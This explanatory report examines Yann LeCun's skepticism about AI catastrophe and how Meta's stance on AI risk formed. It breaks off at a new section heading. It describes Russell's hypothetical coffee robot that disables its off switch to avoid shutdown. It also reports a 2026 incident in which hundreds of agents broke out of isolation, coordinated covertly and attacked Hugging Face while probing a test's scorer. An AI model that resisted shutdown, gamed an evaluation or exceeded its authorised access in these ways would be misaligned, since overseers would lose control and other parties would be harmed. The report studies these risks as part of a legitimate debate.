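# Meta's skepticism about AI catastrophe under Yann LeCun, and what became of it after Meta Superintelligence Labs

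## Who was Yann LeCun at Meta, and what is the dispute about AI risk?

Yann LeCun is a French-born computer scientist who founded the artificial intelligence research lab of Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 and stayed with the company until the end of 2025. He became its best-known scientist and one of the most prominent people arguing that fears of AI destroying humanity are mistaken. Meta used similar arguments, mostly to defend giving its AI models away. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, put new leaders in charge of the company's AI work, and LeCun left to start his own company. He had less power to make decisions at Meta than his fame suggests, which matters a good deal in judging whether the company took its view of the danger from him and whether that view outlasted him.

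### The lab

LeCun made his name with neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. At Bell Labs, which he joined in 1988, he developed the convolutional neural network, a design suited to images. Banks used his system for reading handwritten digits to process cheques, and Smith (2025), in *The rise of Yann LeCun*, reports that at one point it processed 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States. He became a professor at New York University (NYU) in 2003. In 2019 he shared the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

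Facebook announced its new AI lab on 9 December 2013. Drobnis (2013), in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduced the post in which LeCun described an "ambitious, long-term goal" of major advances in AI and said he would direct the lab while keeping a part-time chair at NYU. A news report, *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013), instead emphasized a partnership with the university that would help Facebook exploit its huge store of data.

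The lab was called Facebook AI Research (FAIR), and later Fundamental AI Research. It mostly did academic research, which the San Mateo Daily Journal describes as often not directly tied to immediate commercial products. Quartz reported that Zuckerberg had approached LeCun with "a blank check" to build the best AI lab in the world, and that by early 2018 FAIR had roughly 100 staff in six locations and planned to expand its Paris team from 30 researchers to 60.

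### Two posts, and what lay outside them

LeCun was FAIR's founding director for a little over four years. He hired its researchers, set its direction and managed it. In January 2018 Facebook reorganized its AI work and LeCun moved to a new post as chief AI scientist (SiliconANGLE, *AI research guru Yann LeCun shifts role at Facebook*, 2018). Jérôme Pesenti, who had led development of IBM's Watson, joined as vice president of AI, a job that the South China Morning Post described as newly created. Pesenti took over both FAIR and the Applied Machine Learning group, which built AI into products such as the News Feed.

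As chief AI scientist, LeCun had a grander title but less authority than in his first post. According to Quartz, he kept control of FAIR's research direction but gave up its daily management. He now reported to Pesenti, who reported to the chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, which put two managers between LeCun and Zuckerberg. LeCun said he was "quite happy" to hand over the management of more than a hundred researchers and the job of being the company's AI evangelist, though in practice he kept doing the second job, at least on AI risk. Simons Foundation's *Yann LeCun*, a short biography, gives his rank as vice president. Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun* lists him as chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025.

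LeCun did not run Meta's products or the teams behind most versions of Llama, the company's family of large language models. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns to predict text from enormous quantities of it, which enables it to answer questions, write computer code and hold a conversation. ChatGPT and Claude are built on the same kind of system. In November 2025 LeCun wrote on X that he had played only a "very indirect" role in the first Llama and none in building the rest, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role*. Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025) adds, from the same post, that a small FAIR team in Paris made Llama 1 and a separate product organisation called GenAI made Llama 2, 3 and 4.

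He had reasons to distance himself by then. Llama 4, which The Decoder dates to April 2025, had fallen short of expectations, and he was leaving Meta. Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth, Schroepfer's successor as chief technology officer, were more generous. Both have credited LeCun with laying the foundations of Meta's AI, including Llama, according to Sriram, who covered his departure for Reuters. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since LeCun built the lab that produced the first Llama, but the people who made its successors did not report to him.

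LeCun also did not control company policy. He claims only one role in the later history of Llama, which is having pushed Meta to release Llama 2 openly. If so, he influenced one of Meta's most consequential decisions about AI by persuading the people who had the authority to make it.

### Zuckerberg's votes

At Meta, that authority ultimately rests with Zuckerberg, who is founder, chairman and chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes. Each Class A share carries one vote, and each Class B share carries ten. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which goes to shareholders before the annual meeting, shows that Zuckerberg held 99.8% of the Class B shares and 60.8% of total voting power on 1 April 2026. Based on its share counts, he would have about 13.5% of the votes if every share counted equally. BlackRock, the largest outside holder listed, has 2.8%.

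Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can decide any question that requires only a simple majority, including who sits on the board that supervises him. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that campaigns on corporate conduct, quotes Meta's warning that this control limits the ability of Class A holders to "influence corporate matters". In May 2026 a shareholder proposal on the two-class structure failed with 26.5% of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted his shares against it, as the board recommended, at least two thirds of the other votes must have been in favour.

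As Meta's chief scientist, LeCun could shape what the company said and did about AI risk only as far as Zuckerberg agreed with him or let him.

### The terms of the dispute

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future, even if people survive. Catastrophic risk, the term Meta's own safety documents use, is broader. It covers very large harm that is hard to reverse, including harm well short of extinction, such as an engineered disease that kills millions. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot regain the ability to do so. It can lead to an existential disaster, though a small loss of control need not. In this report, risk skepticism means the view that existential risk from AI is negligible or too remote to guide policy now.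 A risk skeptic can still worry a great deal about fraud or bias.

Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. Goldman (2025) notes in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that the term has no generally accepted formal definition. Companies have still adopted it as a goal. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) quoted Zuckerberg as saying the company was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people".

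A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that it acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Some companies keep them private, so the public can use the model only through the company's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and withdraw the service. Other companies release open weights, which means they publish the numbers. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model or modify it, including by removing its safeguards, and nobody can recall the release. A person who thinks AI could become catastrophically dangerous will see that as a serious problem, whereas a risk skeptic is more likely to see open weights as an inexpensive way to spread a useful technology and keep a few firms from owning it.

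People who take existential risk seriously worry that AI companies are trying to build systems that can plan and act better than their overseers. If such a system's goals differ even somewhat from what its makers intended, it will have reason to avoid correction, because correction would stop it from reaching those goals. Engineers have no proven method for ruling out such a mismatch, and the first serious failure might leave nobody able to fix it. The worry grows with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, at a pace people may not be able to follow. People who hold this view therefore want precautions in place before such systems are built. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expressed this concern on 22 November 2026, when he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement",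 as TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, notes that he was responding to a claimed AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody had yet checked the proof, but the argument about control does not depend on it.

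Risk skeptics answer that this chain of reasoning concerns a machine nobody knows how to build. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, in an interview published on 1 October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry* (2026) summarises a Financial Times interview in which he claimed that LLMs are a dead end on the way to superintelligence because they learn from language and don't understand the physical world. He does not think that machines will always fall short of people, but he thinks further progress requires "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Smith reports that he has put their maturity about a decade away. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that Silicon Valley is "completely hypnotized" by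 current models. If he is right, engineers will design more capable systems step by step and can build in safeguards at each stage. Skeptics add that rules written now against an imaginary machine would slow useful research and mainly suit the large firms that can afford to comply.

The two sides therefore disagree less about whether machines could one day surpass people than about how soon that might happen and whether people will have time to correct their mistakes.

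### Why LeCun is an odd case

Organisational scholars use the word "imprinting" for the process by which an organisation takes on features of its surroundings or leaders during a formative period and keeps them after conditions change. The obvious candidate for such a leader is a founder, who picks the first staff and sets the first habits. LeCun had that role at FAIR, but Facebook was already nine years old when he arrived, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, still controls it. If Meta's position on some question of AI risk still resembles LeCun's, the reason may be his influence, but it may equally be Zuckerberg's influence or a commercial interest in releasing models openly. Because Zuckerberg has stayed, LeCun's departure helps a little in telling these explanations apart.

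### Timeline, 2013 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2013 | Facebook announces its AI research lab, with LeCun as director | Drobnis |
| 2016 | Zuckerberg writes that "we should not be afraid of AI" | Quartz |
| January 2018 | LeCun gives up the directorship of FAIR and becomes chief AI scientist | SiliconANGLE |
| 2019 | LeCun, Hinton and Bengio receive the Turing Award | Smith |
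| Early 2023 | The GenAI team takes over development of Llama | The Decoder |
| April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4 | The Decoder |
| June 2025 | Meta invests $14.3 billion in the data-labelling firm Scale AI and hires its chief executive, Alexandr Wang | Smith |
| 30 June 2025 | Zuckerberg announces Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division that includes FAIR, and names Wang chief AI officer | Goldman |
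| October 2025 | Meta cuts about 600 jobs from its AI division | Smith |
| November 2025 | LeCun confirms that he will leave at the end of the year | Sriram |
| December 2025 | LeCun names Alexandre LeBrun as chief executive of his new company, AMI Labs | Fortune |
| January 2026 | Press reports carry LeCun's verdict that LLMs are a dead end for superintelligence | Storyboard18 |
| 29 April 2026 | Meta reports that it has released the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta |
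| May 2026 | A shareholder proposal on Meta's two-class share structure fails with 26.5% | corpgov |
| 1 October 2026 | Fortune publishes LeCun's statement that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction | Forlini |
| 22 November 2026 | Wang warns that humanity could lose control of superintelligence | TheWrap |

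## Why did LeCun hold that AI would not threaten humanity?

LeCun has claimed since at least 2019 that people will keep control even of machines that surpass them, because the machines will have only the goals their builders give them and engineers will have time to get the design right. His better-known claim is that LLMs are the wrong way to build such machines. Either claim could be true without the other, so they need to be assessed separately.

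### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI systems will have no urge to survive or to rule unless somebody gives them one. People associate intelligence with domination, they wrote, because humans descend from primates among whom clever individuals rose in rank and had more offspring. They described intelligence as only the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, which does not supply the goal. Animals try to survive because natural selection favoured those that did, but no such process shaped AI systems.

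Zador and LeCun supported this with examples from zoology. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely alone and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Males of both species do fight over mates, and Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They dismissed the idea of an accidental AI takeover, but they thought people would almost certainly turn AI into a weapon, and they allowed that superintelligent robots might fight a third world war under human command.

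Critics can accept this argument about evolution and still disagree, usually by citing instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pressed this objection on LeCun in an online discussion of the article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

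Russell imagined a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The coffee is worth 1, and the chance that the person switches the robot off is *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it doesn't press the button and 1 if it does. Pressing is therefore the better choice for any *p* above zero, even if the robot has no fear of death or love of power.

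LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine gave it moronic goals. He said the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. Designers would put safeguard terms into its objective and could add more if it misbehaved in unforeseen ways. If that failed, people could attack the machine physically or send a second machine after it. Zador added that using the button would carry a risk for the robot, because people might retaliate if it attacked them.

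Both men were in effect proposing to penalize the robot for pressing the button. If the penalty is *c*, the robot gets 1 − *c* by pressing, and it will press only when *c* is smaller than *p*. A large enough *c* solves the problem for that button. But the robot can still hide from the person or lock the door, so the designers have to set penalties for those actions too, including ones they haven't thought of. Zador inadvertently gave an example when he suggested that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that people were trying to avoid that too. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many caveats for anyone to write down, and expected commercial pressure to bring machines to market before they were safe enough.

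LeCun is right that the robot has no more reason to preserve itself once the coffee arrives, but this applies only to goals that can be completed. Elliot Olds, who had raised the issue with him, gave the example of making as much money as possible on the stock market, a goal that is never completed.

In the exchange, LeCun used Facebook to show that people can correct a bad objective. He said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell took the same facts as proof of his own point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that connects with billions of people. The example partly supports both men, because Facebook made the kind of mistake that LeCun thought only a very stupid designer would make, and then corrected it. But Russell's argument is about systems that can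 foresee a correction and act to stop it, which Facebook's ranking software could not do.

Yoshua Bengio, who tried to mediate, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of giving machines the right values, whereas Russell was not. If failure killed all eight billion people, the remaining 0.1% would mean eight million expected deaths. LeCun did not concede even a 0.1% risk, because he held that existential threats have to be "explicitly designed as such". I think Russell's coffee robot is a valid counterexample to the underlying idea that dangerous behaviour requires a dangerous drive, so LeCun's argument has to depend on the safeguards.

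### Why he expects language models to stall

LeCun calls today's chatbots "autoregressive" LLMs, meaning that they write one small piece of text at a time and base each piece on what they have already written. In June 2023 he told The Hub, a Canadian outlet, that making such systems bigger would not bring them to human-level intelligence, because they lack essential components and cannot plan. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of his views, adds that an LLM spends the same amount of computation on every response, however hard the question, and cannot think at length as people do about difficult problems. This criticism is weaker now that developers train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. The computation is fixed for each piece of text, not for each answer, so a hard question can get far more computation than an easy one.

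He has also given a short mathematical argument about how errors compound. Suppose an answer takes *n* steps, and each step goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. Suppose also that one wrong step spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is about 37%. It falls below 50% at 69 steps and below 1% by 500. If better training cut the error rate to a tenth, it would still fall to about 37% after 1,000 steps. If the assumptions hold, no LLM can reliably do long tasks.

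The argument's weakness is its assumption that a wrong step is final and that each step fails independently. A model that rereads its work can notice a mistake and go back to fix it, as a person can when doing a calculation. If it fixes nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the 100-step answer is right about 90% of the time. Checking the finished product helps even more. For example, a programmer can test a piece of code. If the tests are reliable and the model makes ten independent attempts, each with a 37% chance of being correct, at least one will pass about 99% of the time. Errors may also cluster on certain problems. A system that fails at every step on one problem in a hundred, and never on the others, still averages a 1% error rate per step but gets 99% of its answers right.

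LeCun's formula does describe cases where neither the model nor anyone else can recognise a mistake, and where attempts fail for the same reason each time. Whether those cases are typical has to be measured. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task at which a model fails half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026 METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more, and METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring beyond 16 hours.

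If failures arrived at a constant rate, as in LeCun's formula, a 60-minute horizon would imply a failure rate of about 1.2% per minute of work, and a 320-minute horizon about 0.2%. The formula might be roughly right about the shape of the curve, but nothing in it keeps *e* from falling, and *e* has fallen a long way. The results show that compounding errors have not imposed the ceiling LeCun expected. But METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear test of success, and an employer would want more than half of them completed, so the results do not refute his broader claim that LLMs lack an understanding of the physical world.

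LeCun told The Hub that autoregressive LLMs would disappear within five years, or by mid-2028. As of late 2026, they are still the basis of the leading systems.

Even if LeCun is right that LLMs will not lead to human-level AI, that does little to support his case on safety. According to Digital Watch, he thinks a different approach could produce human-level AI within five to ten years. The limits of LLMs would then delay it somewhat, but it would still be unclear whether people could control the new systems.

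### Jet engines and guardrails

LeCun told The Hub that nobody has yet invented the architecture for human-level AI, so asking how to make it safe is like asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930. He does not expect such a system to emerge by surprise, because engineers will have to build it deliberately. In his account, they will start with something much less intelligent than a person and run it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. They can turn it off whenever they like and make it smarter gradually. If they can't make it safe, they will stop, as people in the 1950s gave up on nuclear-powered cars.

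This argument has considerable merit, since most technologies did become safe through trial and correction, and few people could have written useful rules for jet engines before seeing one. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a later commentary on LeCun's debate with Bengio, treats an empirical, iterative approach as perhaps the most realistic one available. But the method works only if faults in the weak version resemble faults in the strong one, and if the worst accident leaves people able to investigate it. Engineers could examine the wreckage of a crashed jetliner, and jet engines could not recognise when they were being tested, whereas an AI system capable enough to recognise a test might behave differently outside it.

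The promise to stop is a prediction about companies and governments, and LeCun's expertise in engineering gives it no special weight. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who opposed him in the debate, told The Hub that commercial pressure had already led companies to ignore advice to be careful. They had connected powerful systems to the internet and taught them to write code, despite years of warnings against both. LeCun believed that nobody has an incentive to build dangerous machines, since customers will not want them. That is true of machines that are obviously dangerous to the customer, but less clear for a machine that is useful every day and carries a small risk for everyone else.

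LeCun does have a more specific proposal. In LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he asked how machines could learn to reason and plan, and sketched a design built around a world model. His slides for a colloquium that spring, LeCun (2022), lay out the planning loop:

1. An "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions, starting from the present state of the world.
2. The world model predicts the state that would follow each action.
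3. A cost module scores every predicted state, with lower scores for better ones.
4. The system searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost and carries out the first action or actions.

The cost module has a fixed part, the "intrinsic cost", which contains hard-wired drives, and a trainable part that learns to predict the future intrinsic cost. A designer could write a guardrail into the fixed part, such as a heavy penalty for any state in which a person gets hurt, and the planner would have to factor it into every plan. An ordinary LLM has no such component. This is why LeCun describes such systems as "safe by construction", as Digital Watch phrases it in summarising his position.

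Byrnes (2023) replied in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the design might lead to controllable and even kind AI, but only if somebody solves a hard technical problem in the intrinsic cost module. The world model learns its own representation of the world, and the designer has to write a fixed formula that picks out "a person gets hurt" or "the operators are still in control" from that representation. Nobody knows how to do this. If the formula picks out something that only tends to accompany the real thing, such as smiling faces instead of happy people, the planner will look for ways to produce smiling faces. The trainable part doesn't help, because it learns to predict the same flawed score. The design therefore still has the problem that Russell illustrated with his coffee robot, though its planner is better.

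The system in LeCun's slides can also act without planning. Because planning is slow, the system trains a fast policy to imitate the plans it has found. LeCun calls the slow procedure Mode-2 and the fast one Mode-1. A policy that imitates safe plans will only approximate them. In Mode-1, the guardrail affects behavior only through what the policy has learned, and the system does not check each action against it.

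None of this proves that the design must fail. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes that might deal with the problems he found, but it defends a modified design, not the original. (JEPA, or Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, is LeCun's method for predicting abstract features of a scene instead of every pixel.) LeCun told The Hub that he had a potential solution but had not built it, and so did not know whether it worked. A few sentences later he said that he had a solution and so was not worried. An untested design is a good reason to start a research programme, but it does not justify near-certainty that the problem will be solved.

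### Good machines against bad ones

LeCun argued that if other safeguards failed, well-behaved AI would protect people from harmful AI. In the 2019 exchange he claimed that a machine designed solely to neutralise a rogue superintelligence would always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He compared such machines to a police force with jurisdiction over AI systems only. Four years later he extended the argument to human criminals and terrorists, telling The Hub that they will have powerful AI, but that good people will have more powerful AI because they are more numerous and better funded. His example was social media, where companies rely heavily on AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

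A defensive AI can help only if it is trustworthy, and nobody can build a trustworthy one without knowing how to give a powerful system the right objective. Bengio made a similar point in 2019, when he noted that defensive robots could have the same misaligned values and would be carrying weapons. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful AI to set the objectives, much as one half of a generative adversarial network learns to detect the fakes that the other half produces. Bengio replied that the judging half tends to be biased, and that training the other half against a fixed judge does not work.

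Attack and defence can also differ in difficulty. In the same exchange, LeCun argued that people could defeat a superintelligent machine because a virus can kill a human being despite being far less intelligent. If so, a weak attacker can beat a strong defender, and having the more powerful AI does not guarantee a successful defence. Social media is a forgiving example because a platform that misses one hateful post in twenty is still usable, while a defence against engineered diseases that missed one in twenty would be inadequate.

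Tegmark described a danger to which the argument does not apply. Companies that keep human managers may lose to companies that hand decisions to AI, and the same may happen to armies and governments. People would then lose control gradually through competition, without any rogue machine for the police to stop.

### The Munk Debate

LeCun defended these positions at a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. He and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while Bengio and Tegmark argued for it. A week earlier, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) had reported that LeCun called the threat "preposterously ridiculous".

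Von Wendt's account of the debate, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* (2023), is openly sympathetic to the losing side, Bengio and Tegmark. According to von Wendt, LeCun put the risk at about that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark took to mean one in a hundred million. Tegmark's own figure was above 10%. LeCun and Mitchell agreed on how to vote but on little else. She thought AI would remain below human level for a long time, while he thought superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future and that its builders would make it docile. LeCun's forecast of AI's capabilities was therefore closer to Bengio's than to Mitchell's, and he and Bengio disagreed almost entirely about whether people could control such AI.

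| Audience vote | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After, as first shown | 61% | 39% |
| After, as later corrected | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a narrow win for LeCun and Mitchell, with a swing of three percentage points. Under the rules, the side that changes more minds wins. Before the debate, 92% of the audience had said they were open to changing their minds, and nearly two thirds still supported the motion afterwards. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and it is unclear how many people replied. The result shows that LeCun could argue effectively before a worried audience, but it is not evidence of which side was right.

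### The rogue agents of 2026

LeCun had left Meta by October 2026. That July, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. LeCun told Forlini that this and the other incidents of that summer were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and he blamed the sandboxes meant to contain them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He thought many AI labs lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

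Forlini notes that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible, and that a safety researcher at OpenAI had just named poor cybersecurity as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. LeCun and the researcher agree on the fault but draw opposite conclusions from it. LeCun sees an insecure sandbox as a mistake that competent people can fix, while someone worried about loss of control sees it as evidence of how the most advanced labs behave in practice, even with systems far weaker than the ones they hope to build.

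METR investigated the attack and reported in August 2026, and its findings only partly fit LeCun's account. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were taking part in a test of their hacking skills, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. So somebody had given them a goal, as LeCun says, but nobody had asked them to break into another company, which they did as a means to that goal. This is very close to what Russell described in 2019, so LeCun's phrase "exactly what they've been asked to do" restates Russell's argument more than it rebuts it.

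The incidents also make LeCun's earlier assurances harder to defend. In 2019 he said that designers would have to be "rather incompetent" to leave out a way of correcting a machine's behaviour, and offered this as a reason not to worry. In 2026 he accused many of the leading labs of something close to incompetence but was still not worried. He can reply that early jetliners lost their wings and the industry learned from it, and the July attack was the sort of failure people can learn from. But that reply works only as long as failures stay small enough for that.

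LeCun spent much of the interview on his opponents' motives. He said many people in AI safety have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement with many members who worry about extinction from AI. He called the movement "super toxic" and called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, deluded and later crazy. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, notes that Amodei denies being an effective altruist. LeCun may be right that a shared subculture makes some researchers more fearful than they should be, but this does not answer Russell's argument, and it does little to explain why his fellow Turing laureates, Hinton and Bengio, are deeply concerned. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports that LeCun worries more about large firms shaping regulation to shut out smaller rivals than about extinction.

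### What he has kept and what he has changed

LeCun's argument about motives has hardly changed. In both 2019 and 2023, he used the example of orangutans and added that the most intelligent people are rarely the ones who seek power. He also still makes the comparison with aircraft and believes that builders will stay in charge of what they build.

His view of how far off the problem is has changed more. In 2019 he told Bengio that without "a hint of a beginning of a design" for autonomous AI they were debating the sex of angels. Three years later he published a design of his own. Tegmark remarked in 2023 that LeCun had shortened his timelines, and Digital Watch reports an estimate of five to ten years, close to the five to twenty that Bengio gave at the Munk Debate. Hinton became alarmed when he made a similar revision, but LeCun did not, which suggests that LeCun's confidence never depended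 much on the problem being far off.

He has also shifted on LLMs. In 2023 he told The Hub that autoregressive LLMs were "intrinsically unsafe" and would still be unsafe if they ever reached human-level intelligence. He wasn't worried, because he expected something better to replace them soon. The replacement has not come, and companies have instead given LLMs the ability to act on their own. Yet in October 2026 he was calm about the events of that summer and blamed the sandboxes. The two statements are compatible if LLMs can never become capable enough to do irreparable damage, so his reassurance about present systems now depends heavily on his prediction that they will stall. Recent measurements count against that prediction more than any other part of his case.

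Von Wendt wondered in 2023 whether LeCun really believed his optimistic view or held it because he was Meta's chief scientist. LeCun has since left that job and is still optimistic, so the view was probably his own. He still has a commercial interest in part of the argument, because his new company, AMI Labs, is building world models as an alternative to LLMs.

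## Did Meta's skepticism begin with LeCun or with Mark Zuckerberg?

Zuckerberg was arguing against fears of AI by November 2014, less than a year after he hired LeCun. He does not appear to have spoken publicly about the subject before LeCun arrived. He may have learned his view from LeCun, or he may already have held it and had no need to say so. There is better evidence that LeCun influenced Facebook's openness with its research, which he says he made a condition of taking the job.

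### The bid for DeepMind

While Facebook was looking for a way into AI, Zuckerberg tried to buy DeepMind, a London start-up that wanted to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do anything the human brain can do. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that Google and Facebook were pursuing the company by the end of 2012. DeepMind's founders, led by the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis, thought such a machine could be dangerous and set two conditions for a sale. The buyer could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any artificial general intelligence. Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did but would not agree to the conditions, and they sold to Google for $650 million.

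The refusal probably came before LeCun's appointment, though the published dates leave some doubt. Business Insider places Facebook's serious talks with DeepMind in 2013. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported Google's purchase on 26 January 2014, about seven weeks after Facebook announced its own lab.

This is the closest thing to evidence of Zuckerberg's attitude before LeCun, and it is ambiguous. Someone who took loss of control seriously might have welcomed the board, or at least accepted it. But a founder who controls his company might refuse outside oversight of something he has paid for, whatever he thinks about superintelligence. Zuckerberg may also have objected mainly to the military condition. Google's acceptance doesn't prove that it was more worried, since it may have agreed to the conditions to get the deal. DeepMind's ethics board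 first met in August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale.

The bid is better evidence of what Zuckerberg wanted from an AI lab. He was willing to spend a great deal on a lab whose founders believed AI could destroy humanity or at least needed guarding against, so he cannot have insisted that his researchers be relaxed about the risk.

### LeCun's terms

In an interview with Ball for NYU soon after his appointment, LeCun described how Facebook recruited him. The company wanted advice on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and called him and Yoshua Bengio. Schroepfer asked LeCun whether he would like to join. LeCun said he was happy at NYU and did not want to leave New York, and he suggested other people. Zuckerberg then called him and got the same answer. The two later met in California, and Facebook agreed to let LeCun stay in New York and keep working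 part-time at NYU.

Twelve years later, as he was preparing to leave Meta, LeCun described the terms more fully to Heikkilä in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*. He said that Zuckerberg had invited him to dinner at his home, and that Zuckerberg had agreed to his demand that the lab publish its research results, in addition to the terms about NYU and New York. LeCun hadn't mentioned this condition to Ball, so it depends on his memory of an old conversation, but it fits what he did next. TNW's *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* reports that he immediately made open research the cornerstone of his plans and that FAIR went on to publish almost all of its work.

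LeCun does not mention in either account that he discussed the dangers of AI with Zuckerberg before taking the job. He told Ball that machines as intelligent as people were "far away". Researchers had repeatedly thought they had a solution, he said, only to find that they were driving in fog towards a brick wall. He also said that a robot that learns for itself needs goals and a built-in mechanism to tell it that hurting people is bad. He therefore had two parts of his later case, that human-level AI was far off and that safeguards should be hard-wired, when he arrived at Facebook or very soon afterwards. He was then describing research problems rather than responding to anyone's fears.

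### Why openness suited Facebook

Zuckerberg gave up little by agreeing to publish. Facebook was new to AI research and had to attract people who already had good positions elsewhere, many of them in universities. Academics build their reputations on published work, which they could not have continued to do at a secretive lab. LeCun also told Ball that New York had a pool of people with industrial research experience, and that many Europeans would move there but not to California.

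Openness also made it easier to share staff with universities. In 2018, when Facebook extended its programme of part-time appointments to the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, critics feared a "brain drain" from academia. LeCun told GeekWire that Facebook took only one or two people from each university and was "not too possessive about IP", so ideas could pass between the two employers.

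Facebook could also benefit when outsiders used its tools. For example, researchers elsewhere found faults in PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks that came out of FAIR, and extended it at no cost to Facebook. New recruits often already knew how to use it. The company had some experience of this from publishing its data centre designs in 2011, before it had an AI lab.

Facebook also had less to lose from publication than some of its rivals. It made its money from advertising and, unlike Microsoft, did not rent out computing power through a cloud business. A company with a cloud business can charge customers for access to models that nobody else has, and Metz and colleagues describe how Microsoft's deal with OpenAI gave it a way to build AI into its cloud service. Zuckerberg made a version of this argument about Meta's business in his 2024 letter on open source, but it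 is less certain that he reasoned this way in 2013.

LeCun may therefore have demanded something that Zuckerberg was happy to give. Still, if LeCun's account is accurate, he asked for open publication before he joined, and Zuckerberg agreed. That sequence is clearer than anything known about how Zuckerberg formed his view of AI risk. Zuckerberg did not need an opinion about extinction to agree to publish research papers in 2013. Papers on image recognition posed no such danger, and openness only came to mean giving away the weights of powerful models much later.

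### Dinner with Elon Musk

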